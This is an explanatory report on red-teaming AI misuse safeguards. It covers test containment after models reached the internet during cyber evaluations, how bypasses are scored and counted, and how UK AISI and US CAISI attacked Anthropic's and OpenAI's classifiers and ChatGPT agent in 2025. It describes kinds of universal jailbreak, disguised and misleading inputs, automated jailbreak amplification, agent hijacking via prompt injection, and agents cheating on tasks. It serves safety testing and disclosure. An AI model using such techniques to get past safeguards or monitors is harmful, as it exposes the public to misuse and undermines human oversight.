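Even careful testers make mistakes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design of UK AISI's Zero Energy network, but Help Net Security reports that a router misconfiguration still gave the models a better starting position than intended. The error was inside the simulated network, so it affected the accuracy of the result but did not put outsiders at risk.

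### The pauses and their effect on access

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found signs that Claude had reached the internet. Internal testing resumed after a brief pause. External cyber evaluations of pre-release models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by 31 August under Anthropic's new rules for partners. The rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

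Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 the next day, so outside teams may have had less time than usual to test its hacking ability, though Anthropic doesn't give the exact date external testing restarted.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for longer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute could resume most of its evaluations that week. With NCSC support, it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. Irregular also paused the affected evaluations and added safeguards, and OpenAI began reviewing how it agrees scope, internet access and incident reporting with outside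 testers.

No source shows that the incidents have reduced outside testers' access to models. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI only weeks after the institute's disclosure, which could suggest a link, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* gives another explanation, a wider protectionist shift that British officials saw among US technology companies. The White House's September request was meant to give US authorities the first look at new models. UK AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and its Zero Energy results show that OpenAI was still granting the kind of access that had caused trouble in July.

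The conditions for access have become stricter. A government institute can probably afford sealed environments and live monitoring, but a small research group may struggle to. As a result, developers could end up with fewer testers without deciding to.

### What carries over to safeguard tests

The known cases involving UK AISI and Irregular were capability tests, in which the testers wanted the safeguards off. Many safeguard tests carry less risk of this kind because the testers ask for prohibited information and grade the model's written answers, which can't break into a server by themselves.

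The difference shrinks when testers attack cyber safeguards and then test a successful bypass on long hacking tasks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. Once a bypass works, the tester has an agent without effective safeguards, much like the models in July. Testers should therefore seal the environment from the start, as if the safeguards had already failed. Tests of products that operate websites need similar care, ideally with dummy sites and accounts.

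Helpful-only baselines may be even riskier. The Claude models in the first three Irregular incidents still had their safety training and lacked only the outer layers of safeguards. A helpful-only agent also lacks refusal training, so testers have good reason to run it offline.

Biological safeguard tests create a different hazard, because the logs may contain a working bypass and the dangerous answers it produced. Testers need those records to score the test and help the developer repair the fault. Testers should store the records separately from ordinary project files, restrict who can read them and agree on a date to delete them.

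Containment can also distort the test results. Suppose the product's own safeguards block 60 of 100 attacks, and the test environment's monitor halts another 15 because the agent left its permitted area. Reporting 75 blocked attacks would credit the safeguards with stopping those 15, which they might not have done. The tester should report 60 blocks and 15 interrupted runs, which puts the safeguards' true block rate between 60% and 75%.

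## Running the test and scoring what is found

Testers need a procedure for turning their attacks into a result somebody can act on. UK AISI helped produce two guides to this in 2025. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February, gives developers five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in May, shows how a hypothetical developer could go from the first attack to an estimate of risk.

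Outside testers mostly help with gathering evidence. They can run the attacks themselves or check evidence that the developer has gathered.

### Fixing the claim under test

The developer starts by writing down what the safeguards should prevent. AISI suggests turning a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, into a requirement that the safeguards stop users from using it that way. Testers can then check whether the system meets the requirement.

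The developer should also say which attackers it has in mind. The example safety case covers a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The testers' job at this stage is to insist on a claim they could disprove, such as "a novice would need more than 100 hours to get useful answers to half of these requests". "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague to disprove.

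The developer also lists the safeguards it relies on, including any identity checks and its process for patching new bypasses. Testers who attack only the chat window learn nothing about these two safeguards and should state that in their report.

### Writing the requests and rubrics

Experts on the threat write prohibited requests like those a malicious user would make. The example safety case recommends covering every stage of the harmful project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If troubleshooting makes up 60% of a real project but only 10% of the requests, the results could look reassuring even though the test barely covered the most important part.

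The experts do not show the requests to the people who build the safeguards. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to testers. The developer can substitute milder ones, but it then has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. If it trained them more thoroughly on the substitutes, the score will overstate how well the safeguards work.

Cyber attacks are harder to represent because there are many routes to harm. The paper suggests choosing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

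The experts also write a rubric for each request, listing the specific things a useful answer must contain and the points each is worth. They should finish it before the attacks begin, because a team that has just spent 50 hours on a bypass may score the results too generously. An answer should earn points for correct, usable content, not for length or confidence.

### Measuring the baseline

The testers send the requests, without any attack, to both a helpful-only model and the guarded product. The helpful-only score shows roughly how much a bypass could unlock, while the product's score shows what anyone can get just by asking.

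A poorly measured baseline can invalidate the test. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent can use changes its measured capability, so the baseline needs the same limit as the model under attack. Agents also cheat on some tasks, which raises the baseline and makes a bypass look less effective than it is. Someone should read a sample of the transcripts before trusting the score.

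### Attacking by hand and by machine

In the example safety case, the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with what they extract. None of them should own shares in the developer, because shareholders would profit if the safeguards appeared to hold. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, to keep the others motivated. This rule seems doubtful, since a tester pursuing an unusual idea may find nothing for weeks, and the paper also calls for a diverse team.

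Testers can word a request however they like, take the requests in any order, and assemble an answer from several conversations. They can submit an answer for grading at most once every five minutes, and they see the score.

It is less obvious whether testers should know the correct answers in advance. A real novice doesn't, and wastes time on wrong ones, so the most realistic test hides the answers and penalises bad submissions. But testers who work for months will see the same requests again. Showing them the answers makes the attack easier and the result more cautious, as long as somebody checks that they aren't giving the model the answer to repeat. The paper settles on hiding the answers but not penalising bad submissions.

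Automated search complements manual testing because people are probably better at inventing new kinds of attack, while a program can try thousands of variations on each one overnight. Testers should record both their hours and the computing power they use.

Sending the system a fixed list of prompts is cheaper but doesn't replace either kind of attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the examples in its biology evaluation and 80.6% in its cybersecurity evaluation. UK AISI still got past the cyber safeguards, since its testers could adapt when an attack failed. In November 2026, AISI published a case study showing that the choice of attacks can also make evaluations of monitors misleading.

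### Confirming that a bypass works

A large search will produce some candidates that succeed by luck. Suppose a program tries 1,000 useless candidates on five requests, and each has a 1% chance of getting through all five. About ten of them will look universal. The testers should therefore keep the wording of a promising candidate unchanged and run it on the whole set, including requests they left out of the search.

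Testers should run each request several times, because the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. A bypass that works on 30% of tries will work at least once in five tries about 83% of the time. Testers should report both the success rate per try and the rate over several tries, because an attacker can also retry, but each failure may increase the risk of a ban.

Whether a bypass counts as universal depends on the definition. The example safety case requires answers as good as those from a model without restrictions. OpenAI's first filter for GPT-5.6 required only that the bypass produce prohibited answers on several examples. A bypass that preserves three-quarters of the value of every answer would pass OpenAI's filter but fail the safety case's definition.

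### Scoring an invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a team has ten requests, each with a rubric worth five points. The helpful-only model scores 40 of the 50 points. The guarded product scores 2 when the testers ask plainly and 30 when they use a candidate bypass.

The safeguards removed 38 points of help (40 − 2), and the bypass recovered 28 of them (30 − 2), or 74%. The team subtracts the 2 points because anyone can get them without a bypass. Dividing 30 by 40 would give nearly the same result, 75%, but the subtraction matters more when the product gives more help without a bypass. If the product had earned 20 points when asked plainly, the bypass would have recovered only half of the missing help, but dividing 30 by 40 would still give 75%.

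The same 74% can result from quite different failures. Suppose the helpful-only model earned four points on each of ten requests. The bypass might earn about three points on every request, which would give an attacker most of each step and a chance of finding the missing details elsewhere. Or it might earn four points on seven requests and almost nothing on the other three, which would leave an attacker who needs every step stuck on those three. The total doesn't distinguish these cases, so the team should publish scores for each stage of the project.

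The bypass also fell ten points short of the baseline, and the team can find out why by running it on the helpful-only model. If that model's score drops from 40 to 32, the bypass accounts for eight of the ten points because it makes the answers worse, and the safeguards are probably responsible for only the other two. The eight points should give the developer little reassurance, because a better bypass might avoid that loss.

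### Counting the effort

The next question is how hard the bypass was to find. Suppose three testers spent a total of 90 hours and abandoned several approaches before they found one that worked, which took 12 hours to develop. With bans switched off, they also triggered 450 account flags. If the company normally bans an account after 15 flags, an outsider working the same way would have lost 30 accounts. Replacing them at two hours each would add 60 hours.

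| What the team counts | Hours |
|---|---|
| Copying the finished bypass from someone else | 1 |
| Developing the approach that worked | 12 |
| All the team's work, including dead ends | 90 |
| All the work, plus replacing 30 banned accounts | 150 |

A newspaper's report that the safeguards fell in 12 hours and the developer's reply that it would take 150 could both be true. The larger figure is the better estimate of how long the first person would take to find the bypass, provided the testers had no inside help. If that person publishes it, the smallest figure is the better estimate for everyone else.

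The two hours for each account come from a separate test. In the example safety case, testers keep their accounts, because losing them would waste their time. The system notifies them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't try, though the adjustment is bound to be rough.

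Using a finished bypass can also trigger flags. If it triggers one per request, a project of 90 requests would require six more accounts, or 12 more hours.

### From hours to risk

A developer still has to decide whether 150 hours is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) describes an "uplift model" as the main contribution of the example safety case. The model estimates how much harm an AI product adds compared with a world without the product.

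Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Capability tests measure how much a helpful-only model would raise the chance of success, and the safeguard test measures how much time the safeguards add. An attacker who needs *r* requests and makes *Q* a day takes *r/Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker takes *r/Q* + *E(r)* days to reach the same chance of success, where *E(r)* is the time spent evading the safeguards.

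In the invented example, 90 requests at three a day take 30 days. Finding the bypass and replacing accounts adds 162 hours, or about 20 eight-hour working days, for a total of about 50 days. Suppose 100 people start such a project each year, and 50 would persist for 30 days but only 20 for 50 days. The safeguards then cut the number who get through all their requests from 50 to 20. If somebody publishes the bypass, the others need only about 13 extra hours, and nearly all of that benefit disappears.

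The paper simulates this kind of collapse. With its example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that repaired the safeguards or restricted access within a month would have acted in time. But the paper describes the simulation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model also assumes that the attacker's project is slow and requires many requests. An attacker who needs only a few answers could finish before the developer responded, which makes the method less convincing for some cyber attacks.

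The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes using sensitivity analysis to find which inputs matter most. In the example, the result depends heavily on the estimate of persistence. If 45 people would keep trying for 50 days instead of 20, the safeguards would stop only five people a year, and more red-teaming would not reveal the error in the estimate.

### Common faults and their signs

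Testing too few requests can make a bypass look universal. A bypass that works on only 55% of requests will succeed on five out of five about one time in twenty. Fifty out of fifty is much stronger evidence, so a percentage reported without a count deserves suspicion. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, which is better than picking a round number in advance.

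Teams often use another AI model to apply the rubrics, and it may be too lenient, rewarding answers that are long and confident but wrong. In the invented example, if a biologist gives the answers obtained through the bypass 12 points instead of 30, the bypass recovers 10 of 38 points, or 26%, and is a much smaller problem. Signs of leniency include a bypass that scores higher than the helpful-only model, or a guarded product that earns many points for polite refusals. The opposite error, treating harmful answers as harmless, makes safeguards look better than they are. OpenAI warns that the automated labels it uses to forecast prohibited content may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. Experts should mark a random sample without seeing the grader's scores, and testers should report how often the two agreed.

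Results can mislead when the tested version differs from the launch configuration. Frontier Model Forum guidance notes that results can depend on how closely a test matches real conditions, including details such as rate limits and delays. The usual sign of a mismatch is missing information in the report, such as which safeguard layers were on or the date of the version tested. A reader could easily misapply the results for GPT-5.6. Its system card makes clear that one of the jailbreak tests attacks the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. Two models in the family, Sol and Terra, also have activation classifiers that the third, Luna, lacks, so a good result for Sol may not carry over to Luna.

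Some differences between the test system and the public product are reasonable if the developer explains them. In the example safety case, the public product patches itself every 24 hours, while the test system does so after 24 hours or after a tester gets three requests answered, whichever comes first. Otherwise a tester with a new bypass could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, whereas the paper assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day.

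**Effort left unreported.** Phrases such as "extensive red-teaming" are a warning sign, and so is a count of bypasses without the hours spent finding them. According to the blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence for their biological safeguards, though not a full safety case, while Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information. A useful report gives each tester's hours, including time spent on dead ends, along with the computing power, the flags and what the testers could see. Teams should log all of this as they work, because few people can remember a month later how long they spent on a failed idea.

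## Worked case: the UK and US institutes test Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

UK AISI and US CAISI spent much of 2025 attacking the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. The work with Anthropic grew out of consultations over the previous year and covered the classifiers around Claude Opus 4, released in May, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT agent (17 July) and GPT-5 (7 August). In its best-documented test, in July, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent.

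The results became public on 12 September, when each company published its own account. UK AISI added a statement that contained no findings and referred readers to the companies' posts, so almost all the public evidence comes from the companies under test. Readers can check some of it against the companies' system cards and a later Anthropic paper.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main defence against people using Claude to make weapons is a set of classifiers called Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced the method. Developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and block. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and Anthropic trains smaller models on them to tell the two apart. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new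 examples instead of collecting them by hand.

The first version used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read the answer while the model was writing it, without seeing the prompt, and could cut it off.

Anthropic sets the score at which the system blocks a conversation, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but refuses more innocent users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all from Anthropic, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about one query in 260, and added 23% to computing costs. They thought the refusals and added expense limited its use in a real product.

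Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model in the same family, stayed under a lower standard of protection. The government findings on Opus 4's classifiers therefore don't apply to every Claude model of that year.

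The classifiers were also designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it accepted weaker protection against someone who needs only a few. At the launch, the company said it expected people to discover new jailbreaks.

Before the launch, the best public evidence on how well the classifiers worked came from Anthropic's public challenge that February. Anthropic estimated that the four people who passed every level each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after they had answers to seven of the eight questions, the last one took them at least three more hours of active work. A "universal" bypass may therefore still need considerable adjustment for each new question.

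The answers from successful bypasses were also somewhat worse than an unprotected model's, earning about 69% as many points across the eight questions. The true loss in quality may be smaller, because participants usually moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score.

Anthropic warned that the classifiers it was about to deploy were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to refuse fewer harmless requests. Either change could make them easier to bypass, so testing the launch versions was more useful than testing the old ones again. The two institutes were among the outside groups that tested the launch versions.

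### What the institutes found at Anthropic

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers, then newer versions as it improved them. The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic grouped their findings under five headings, and described a response to each:

| What the testers found | Anthropic's response by 12 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misleading text in a conversation could stop early classifiers from flagging it | Patched the weaknesses |
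| A sophisticated universal jailbreak kept harmful exchanges hidden from the standard checks | Restructured the safeguard architecture |
| Classifiers missed harmful requests in disguised form | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks designed around Anthropic's particular defences exploited blind spots in the filters | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| An automated system turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards |

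Three of the five headings involve universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic had designed the classifiers to prevent. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because the testers worked with classifier scores and design documents that ordinary users never see, and some of the versions they beat were prototypes that never protected a public product. But Anthropic doesn't say which of the universal jailbreaks worked on the launch configuration of Opus 4 or Opus 4.1, which is what someone judging the risk to the public would most want to know.

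If an automated system like this one can improve a weak jailbreak until it works on nearly every request, the weak version is a much bigger problem than its score suggests. A company might otherwise reasonably rank it near the bottom of its findings, because it works on few requests or makes the model's answers worse.

Besides commenting on individual bypasses, the institutes questioned what evidence Anthropic needed for its claims about threats, how it monitored models after release, and how quickly it could respond to a new attack. Anthropic called this feedback invaluable but didn't describe anything it had changed as a result.

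### The difference between a patch and a redesign

According to Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report, the company can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days without major changes to the rest of the system, but an attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require new defence techniques or a new architecture, which takes weeks to months.

A patch can work when a classifier has the information it needs but misclassifies the input. Developers can give it more examples of the kind it got wrong, or make it ignore the text that misled it. The misleading text in the first row of the table seems to be such a case, and Anthropic reported it as patched.

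The first version's output classifier received the answer without the question. An answer can look harmless by itself and be harmful only as a reply to a particular question, so no amount of training could have made the classifier detect such cases reliably. Blocking one jailbreak of this kind would have left the attacker free to try another.

Anthropic did not describe its new architecture in September, but it is probably the one that Cunningham and colleagues presented the following January. That design replaced the two separate classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches alongside it. Cunningham and colleagues say Anthropic's own further testing found the flaws in the old design. They thank UK AISI, US CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions, but don't credit any of them with prompting the change. Anthropic's September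 post does credit the government testers, so the two accounts only partly agree.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the redesign to the jailbreak being too severe to patch. Anthropic said it wanted to address the whole class of weakness. These reasons differ, because a severe jailbreak might need only a quick correction, and a mild one could justify a redesign if it revealed a structural fault.

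Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid red-teamers, who tried to get answers to eight prohibited questions. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
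|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap exchange classifier, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, which also reads the protected model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier allowed fewer than half as many serious attacks per query as the old design, but the counts are too small to be decisive. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The three newer designs together allowed 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence, although Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes along the way.

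Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight answers at that level of detail, and it took 100 hours to find.

Attacks of the kind the old design missed tend to make the model's answers worse, whichever classifier is in place. The paper measured this for two such attacks, using very hard science questions unrelated to weapons. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker would have got through the old classifiers but received noticeably worse help. The paper treats this as limited reassurance, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could design a third that degrades the answers less.

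The exchange classifier made the safeguards 50% more expensive to run, and Anthropic reduced the cost only later. A smaller developer with the same flaw might have patched individual jailbreaks for a long time before paying for a new design.

A redesign doesn't end the search for bypasses, either. The bounty testers, who had sent more than half a million queries, found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions under the third design in the table. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't name them. The description would fit the institutes, given the automated system that Anthropic had described in September, but it would fit other specialist teams too.

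### UK AISI and OpenAI, May to August

UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week, and their work was not tied to a single product launch.

The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI grouped its fixes into three kinds.

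Some of the fixes were engineering changes to the product. UK AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Better classifiers would not have helped, because the faults kept the safeguards from acting on the material at all.

Others were fixes to how OpenAI had implemented its policy enforcement. OpenAI gives no example, but the description would fit a case in which the written rules clearly prohibited an answer and the software didn't apply them properly.

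The third kind was focused training to improve parts of the classifiers. OpenAI also collected the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, by hand and with automated attacks, against OpenAI's monitoring systems. It used them to strengthen the monitors and measure the improvement, and the same jailbreaks can be reused to test later versions.

That summer, OpenAI published results for the safety monitor on a deliberately difficult set of biology conversations, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have caught, and about a third of the conversations it flagged were harmless. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer hard cases, so these figures don't reflect typical performance, but they suggest how much opportunity a skilled attacker had to evade the monitor.

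### The seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent

News stories often mention seven universal attacks that UK AISI found before the launch of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) confirms the number. OpenAI had given the UK and US institutes early access to prototypes and specific biological requests to use in testing. The testers found the seven attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. OpenAI wrote only that "they" had found them, in a paragraph that begins with both institutes, but the surrounding sentences are about UK AISI, so UK AISI almost certainly found all seven.

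The early testing took place on o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier set of safeguards. The seven attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, which shows that replacing a model doesn't by itself remove its weaknesses. This is a good reason to start testing before a new model is ready, because the old system's results gave OpenAI a list of bypasses to check for on the new one.

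OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would share the updated system with the testers for further work. On 17 July, readers had OpenAI's word that the patches worked, but no published retest from the testers who had found the attacks. OpenAI also supplied the prohibited requests, which let the testers look for ways past the safeguards but made them less likely to find dangerous topics that OpenAI's policy had overlooked.

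VentureBeat credited the seven attacks inconsistently, first to OpenAI's 16 contracted biologists and later in the same article to UK AISI. It also listed them alongside thefts of documents and instructions hidden on web pages, which are a different kind of problem.

### GPT-5 and UK AISI's closing view

GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, so OpenAI did not test them again for the launch. UK AISI attacked GPT-5 and the monitoring models together and found several jailbreaks that bypassed GPT-5's own refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of most of these jailbreaks.

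One jailbreak evaded every layer, and OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it was still patching this one. It added that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost the account. OpenAI may well be right, but its argument leaves account enforcement as the main remaining defence against a bypass it knew about. The September post does not report whether the patch worked or when OpenAI finished it.

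According to OpenAI's September post, UK AISI thought that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger, and that by the end of the rapid testing a universal attack on it required using sophisticated techniques and triggering many moderation flags.

That view applies only to the whole system, including the monitor. The model's own refusals were much easier to beat. It also describes the system in late summer 2025, after repeated repairs, and may not hold for later models. The flags would do little to stop someone who obtained a finished attack.

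The flags also have to lead to a ban, and UK AISI tested with bans switched off. OpenAI's ordinary process did catch the contracted biologists, but they used ChatGPT agent on a website, where one person generally has one account. GPT-5 was also available through the API, which lets outside developers build products on the model, so an attacker might be one of a developer's many customers. OpenAI introduced an optional label that developers can attach to each customer's requests. If OpenAI sees repeated harmful requests, it recommends using the label and may cut off developers who refuse. This is a sensible measure, but a ban is still less certain through the API than on OpenAI's own website.

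### CAISI's July test of ChatGPT agent's security

CAISI's July test concerned a different danger, that an outsider could take control of ChatGPT agent and act as its user on sites where the user had logged in. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the version OpenAI had released.

CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, they would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. The team also used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws.

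CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers had initially dismissed the flaws as unexploitable, but OpenAI's post attributes that judgement to CAISI. The difference matters a little, because CyberScoop's version makes the company look complacent, while in OpenAI's version the testers kept working on a finding they had nearly written off.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. That speed isn't evidence that OpenAI could fix a universal jailbreak as quickly. A fault in ordinary software usually has a definite location, and blocking one step can stop an attack that needs several. Anthropic's redesign addressed a broader problem, because its classifier lacked information it needed.

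Here CAISI tested product security rather than misuse safeguards. The attacker was an outsider and the victim was the user, whereas in UK AISI's tests the user was the attacker and the potential victims were other people. A misuse safeguard would have little reason to intervene in CAISI's test, since the user has asked for nothing harmful.

The system card keeps the two apart in the same way. OpenAI lists biological safeguards in one part and defences against "prompt injection" in another. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, so that it follows them instead of its user. The protections include asking the user to confirm certain actions, pausing when the user looks away from sensitive sites, and limiting the agent's network access. (Anthropic used the same term for the misleading text that fooled its early classifiers, but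 there the person planting the text was the user.)

OpenAI's own results also show that one of the two kinds of defence can improve while the other gets worse. In one test, ChatGPT agent ignored planted instructions 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the newer version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. In a harder test, where the instructions tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time and the newer Operator 75%. The newer Operator did better than ChatGPT agent on two of the three tests. These figures compare ChatGPT agent with an older product, though VentureBeat presented similar ones as improvements that followed from the red-teaming.

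CAISI also worked on misuse. It had access to prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards and evaluated GPT-5's safeguards under an updated agreement. OpenAI published no separate results from this work, so CAISI's only detailed public finding at OpenAI that year concerns product security.

### What the companies left out

Neither company published how many hours the government testers worked, though OpenAI did publish FAR.AI's hours for the same two products. Without a figure for UK AISI, outsiders cannot tell whether it found seven universal attacks because of greater skill, better access or more time.

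The only success rate in the two September posts is CAISI's, at roughly 50%, and OpenAI did not say how many attempts it was based on. If the team succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The posts give no success rate for the misuse findings, so readers cannot tell whether a jailbreak worked every time or only occasionally. The companies also did not report how much detail most of the jailbreaks extracted compared with an unprotected model, though Anthropic had helpful-only versions available for that comparison.

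The counts are also hard to interpret. OpenAI counted reports, and one report can contain several faults. Anthropic gave no count and didn't separate the British findings from the American ones. Adam Beaumont (2025), UK AISI's director, later wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's work with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new paths to universal jailbreaks. This supports the companies' general account, but he didn't divide the total between them or rank the vulnerabilities by severity.

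The companies deserve some credit for what they disclosed. Anthropic could have described its new architecture as a planned improvement without mentioning the jailbreak that prompted it, and OpenAI could have left out the attack that got through every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. But both had a say in which failures to describe, and most of the failures in the September posts appear alongside a fix.

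Neither post lists the weaknesses that remained open, but at least two were unresolved when the companies last described them in 2025: the universal jailbreak that the automated system produced at Anthropic, and the GPT-5 jailbreak that OpenAI was patching in August. Neither company published a date for its fix.

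## Reporting, repairing and retesting

After testers find a bypass, they have to write it up, the developer has to reproduce it on its own systems, and somebody has to judge how serious it is. Engineers then change the safeguards, and ideally the testers attack the new version. OpenAI and Anthropic published little about these steps in 2025. OpenAI's 2026 system cards give more detail, including the results of UK AISI's cyber tests.

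### Borrowing from software security

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), an American body, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), has since 1988 taken reports of software security flaws from the people who find them, arranged repairs with the affected companies, and helped both sides agree when to publish. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

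NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* sets out the ordinary process. A company publishes a contact address and a policy on what finders may do. Each report gets a reference number. Staff follow the finder's steps to check that the flaw is real, then rate its severity by a consistent method, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. They pass it to a team for repair, or close it as a duplicate, as out of scope, or as useful information that doesn't justify a fix. The toolkit's model policy promises a reply within five working days and aims for a rating within ten. When the repair is ready, the company tells the finder, who may be able to test it. The toolkit advises companies not to force finders to sign non-disclosure agreements.

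On 2 September 2025 Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of UK AISI published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far this approach suits AI safeguards. They thought the new bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they wanted developers to have mature security management first, because otherwise staff might mishandle reported bypasses.

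Most of the administration used for software bugs also applies to safeguard bypasses, which need a reference number, an owner and a reply to the finder. The NCSC and UK AISI left the harder questions open: how to repair a weakness, how to rate it without knowing where somebody will use the model, and what to do about an attack that also works on other companies' models.

*Position* (2024) argues that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. That seems too pessimistic about an arranged test, which involves one developer, a known team of testers and a contract. The argument is more convincing when several companies' models share a weakness.

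### What a usable report contains

A report on a safeguard bypass needs roughly the same fields as the software report in the NCSC's toolkit, but some of the contents change:

| Field | Software bug | Safeguard bypass |
|---|---|---|
| System | Web address, product or service | Model version, date, and which safeguard layers were on |
| Type of weakness | A category from a standard list | The layer that failed, and the policy rule that the answer broke |
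| Steps to reproduce | Clear instructions, with example code if possible | The full conversation and settings, in secure storage |
| Reliability | Usually unnecessary | Successes and attempts for each request |
| Severity | A score on a standard scale | How many requests it covers, how good the answers are, and how long it took to find |

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, recommends some of these additions, including the policies the flaw violates and a measure of how often it occurs.

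The developer needs to know how often a bypass works to reproduce it. Suppose a tester finds a bypass that, with repeated tries, gets useful hacking help on eight of ten prohibited requests, but only about one try in five works. A developer that tried it three times would see only refusals about half the time, and might close the report as a false alarm. With 20 tries, it would miss the bypass only about 1% of the time.

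Testers should report what they observed separately from what they think caused it. They may believe that the attack confused the safety monitor, but the developer has the logs and can check. If the testers know which parts of the attack they can remove without making it fail, they should say so, because this narrows down the cause.

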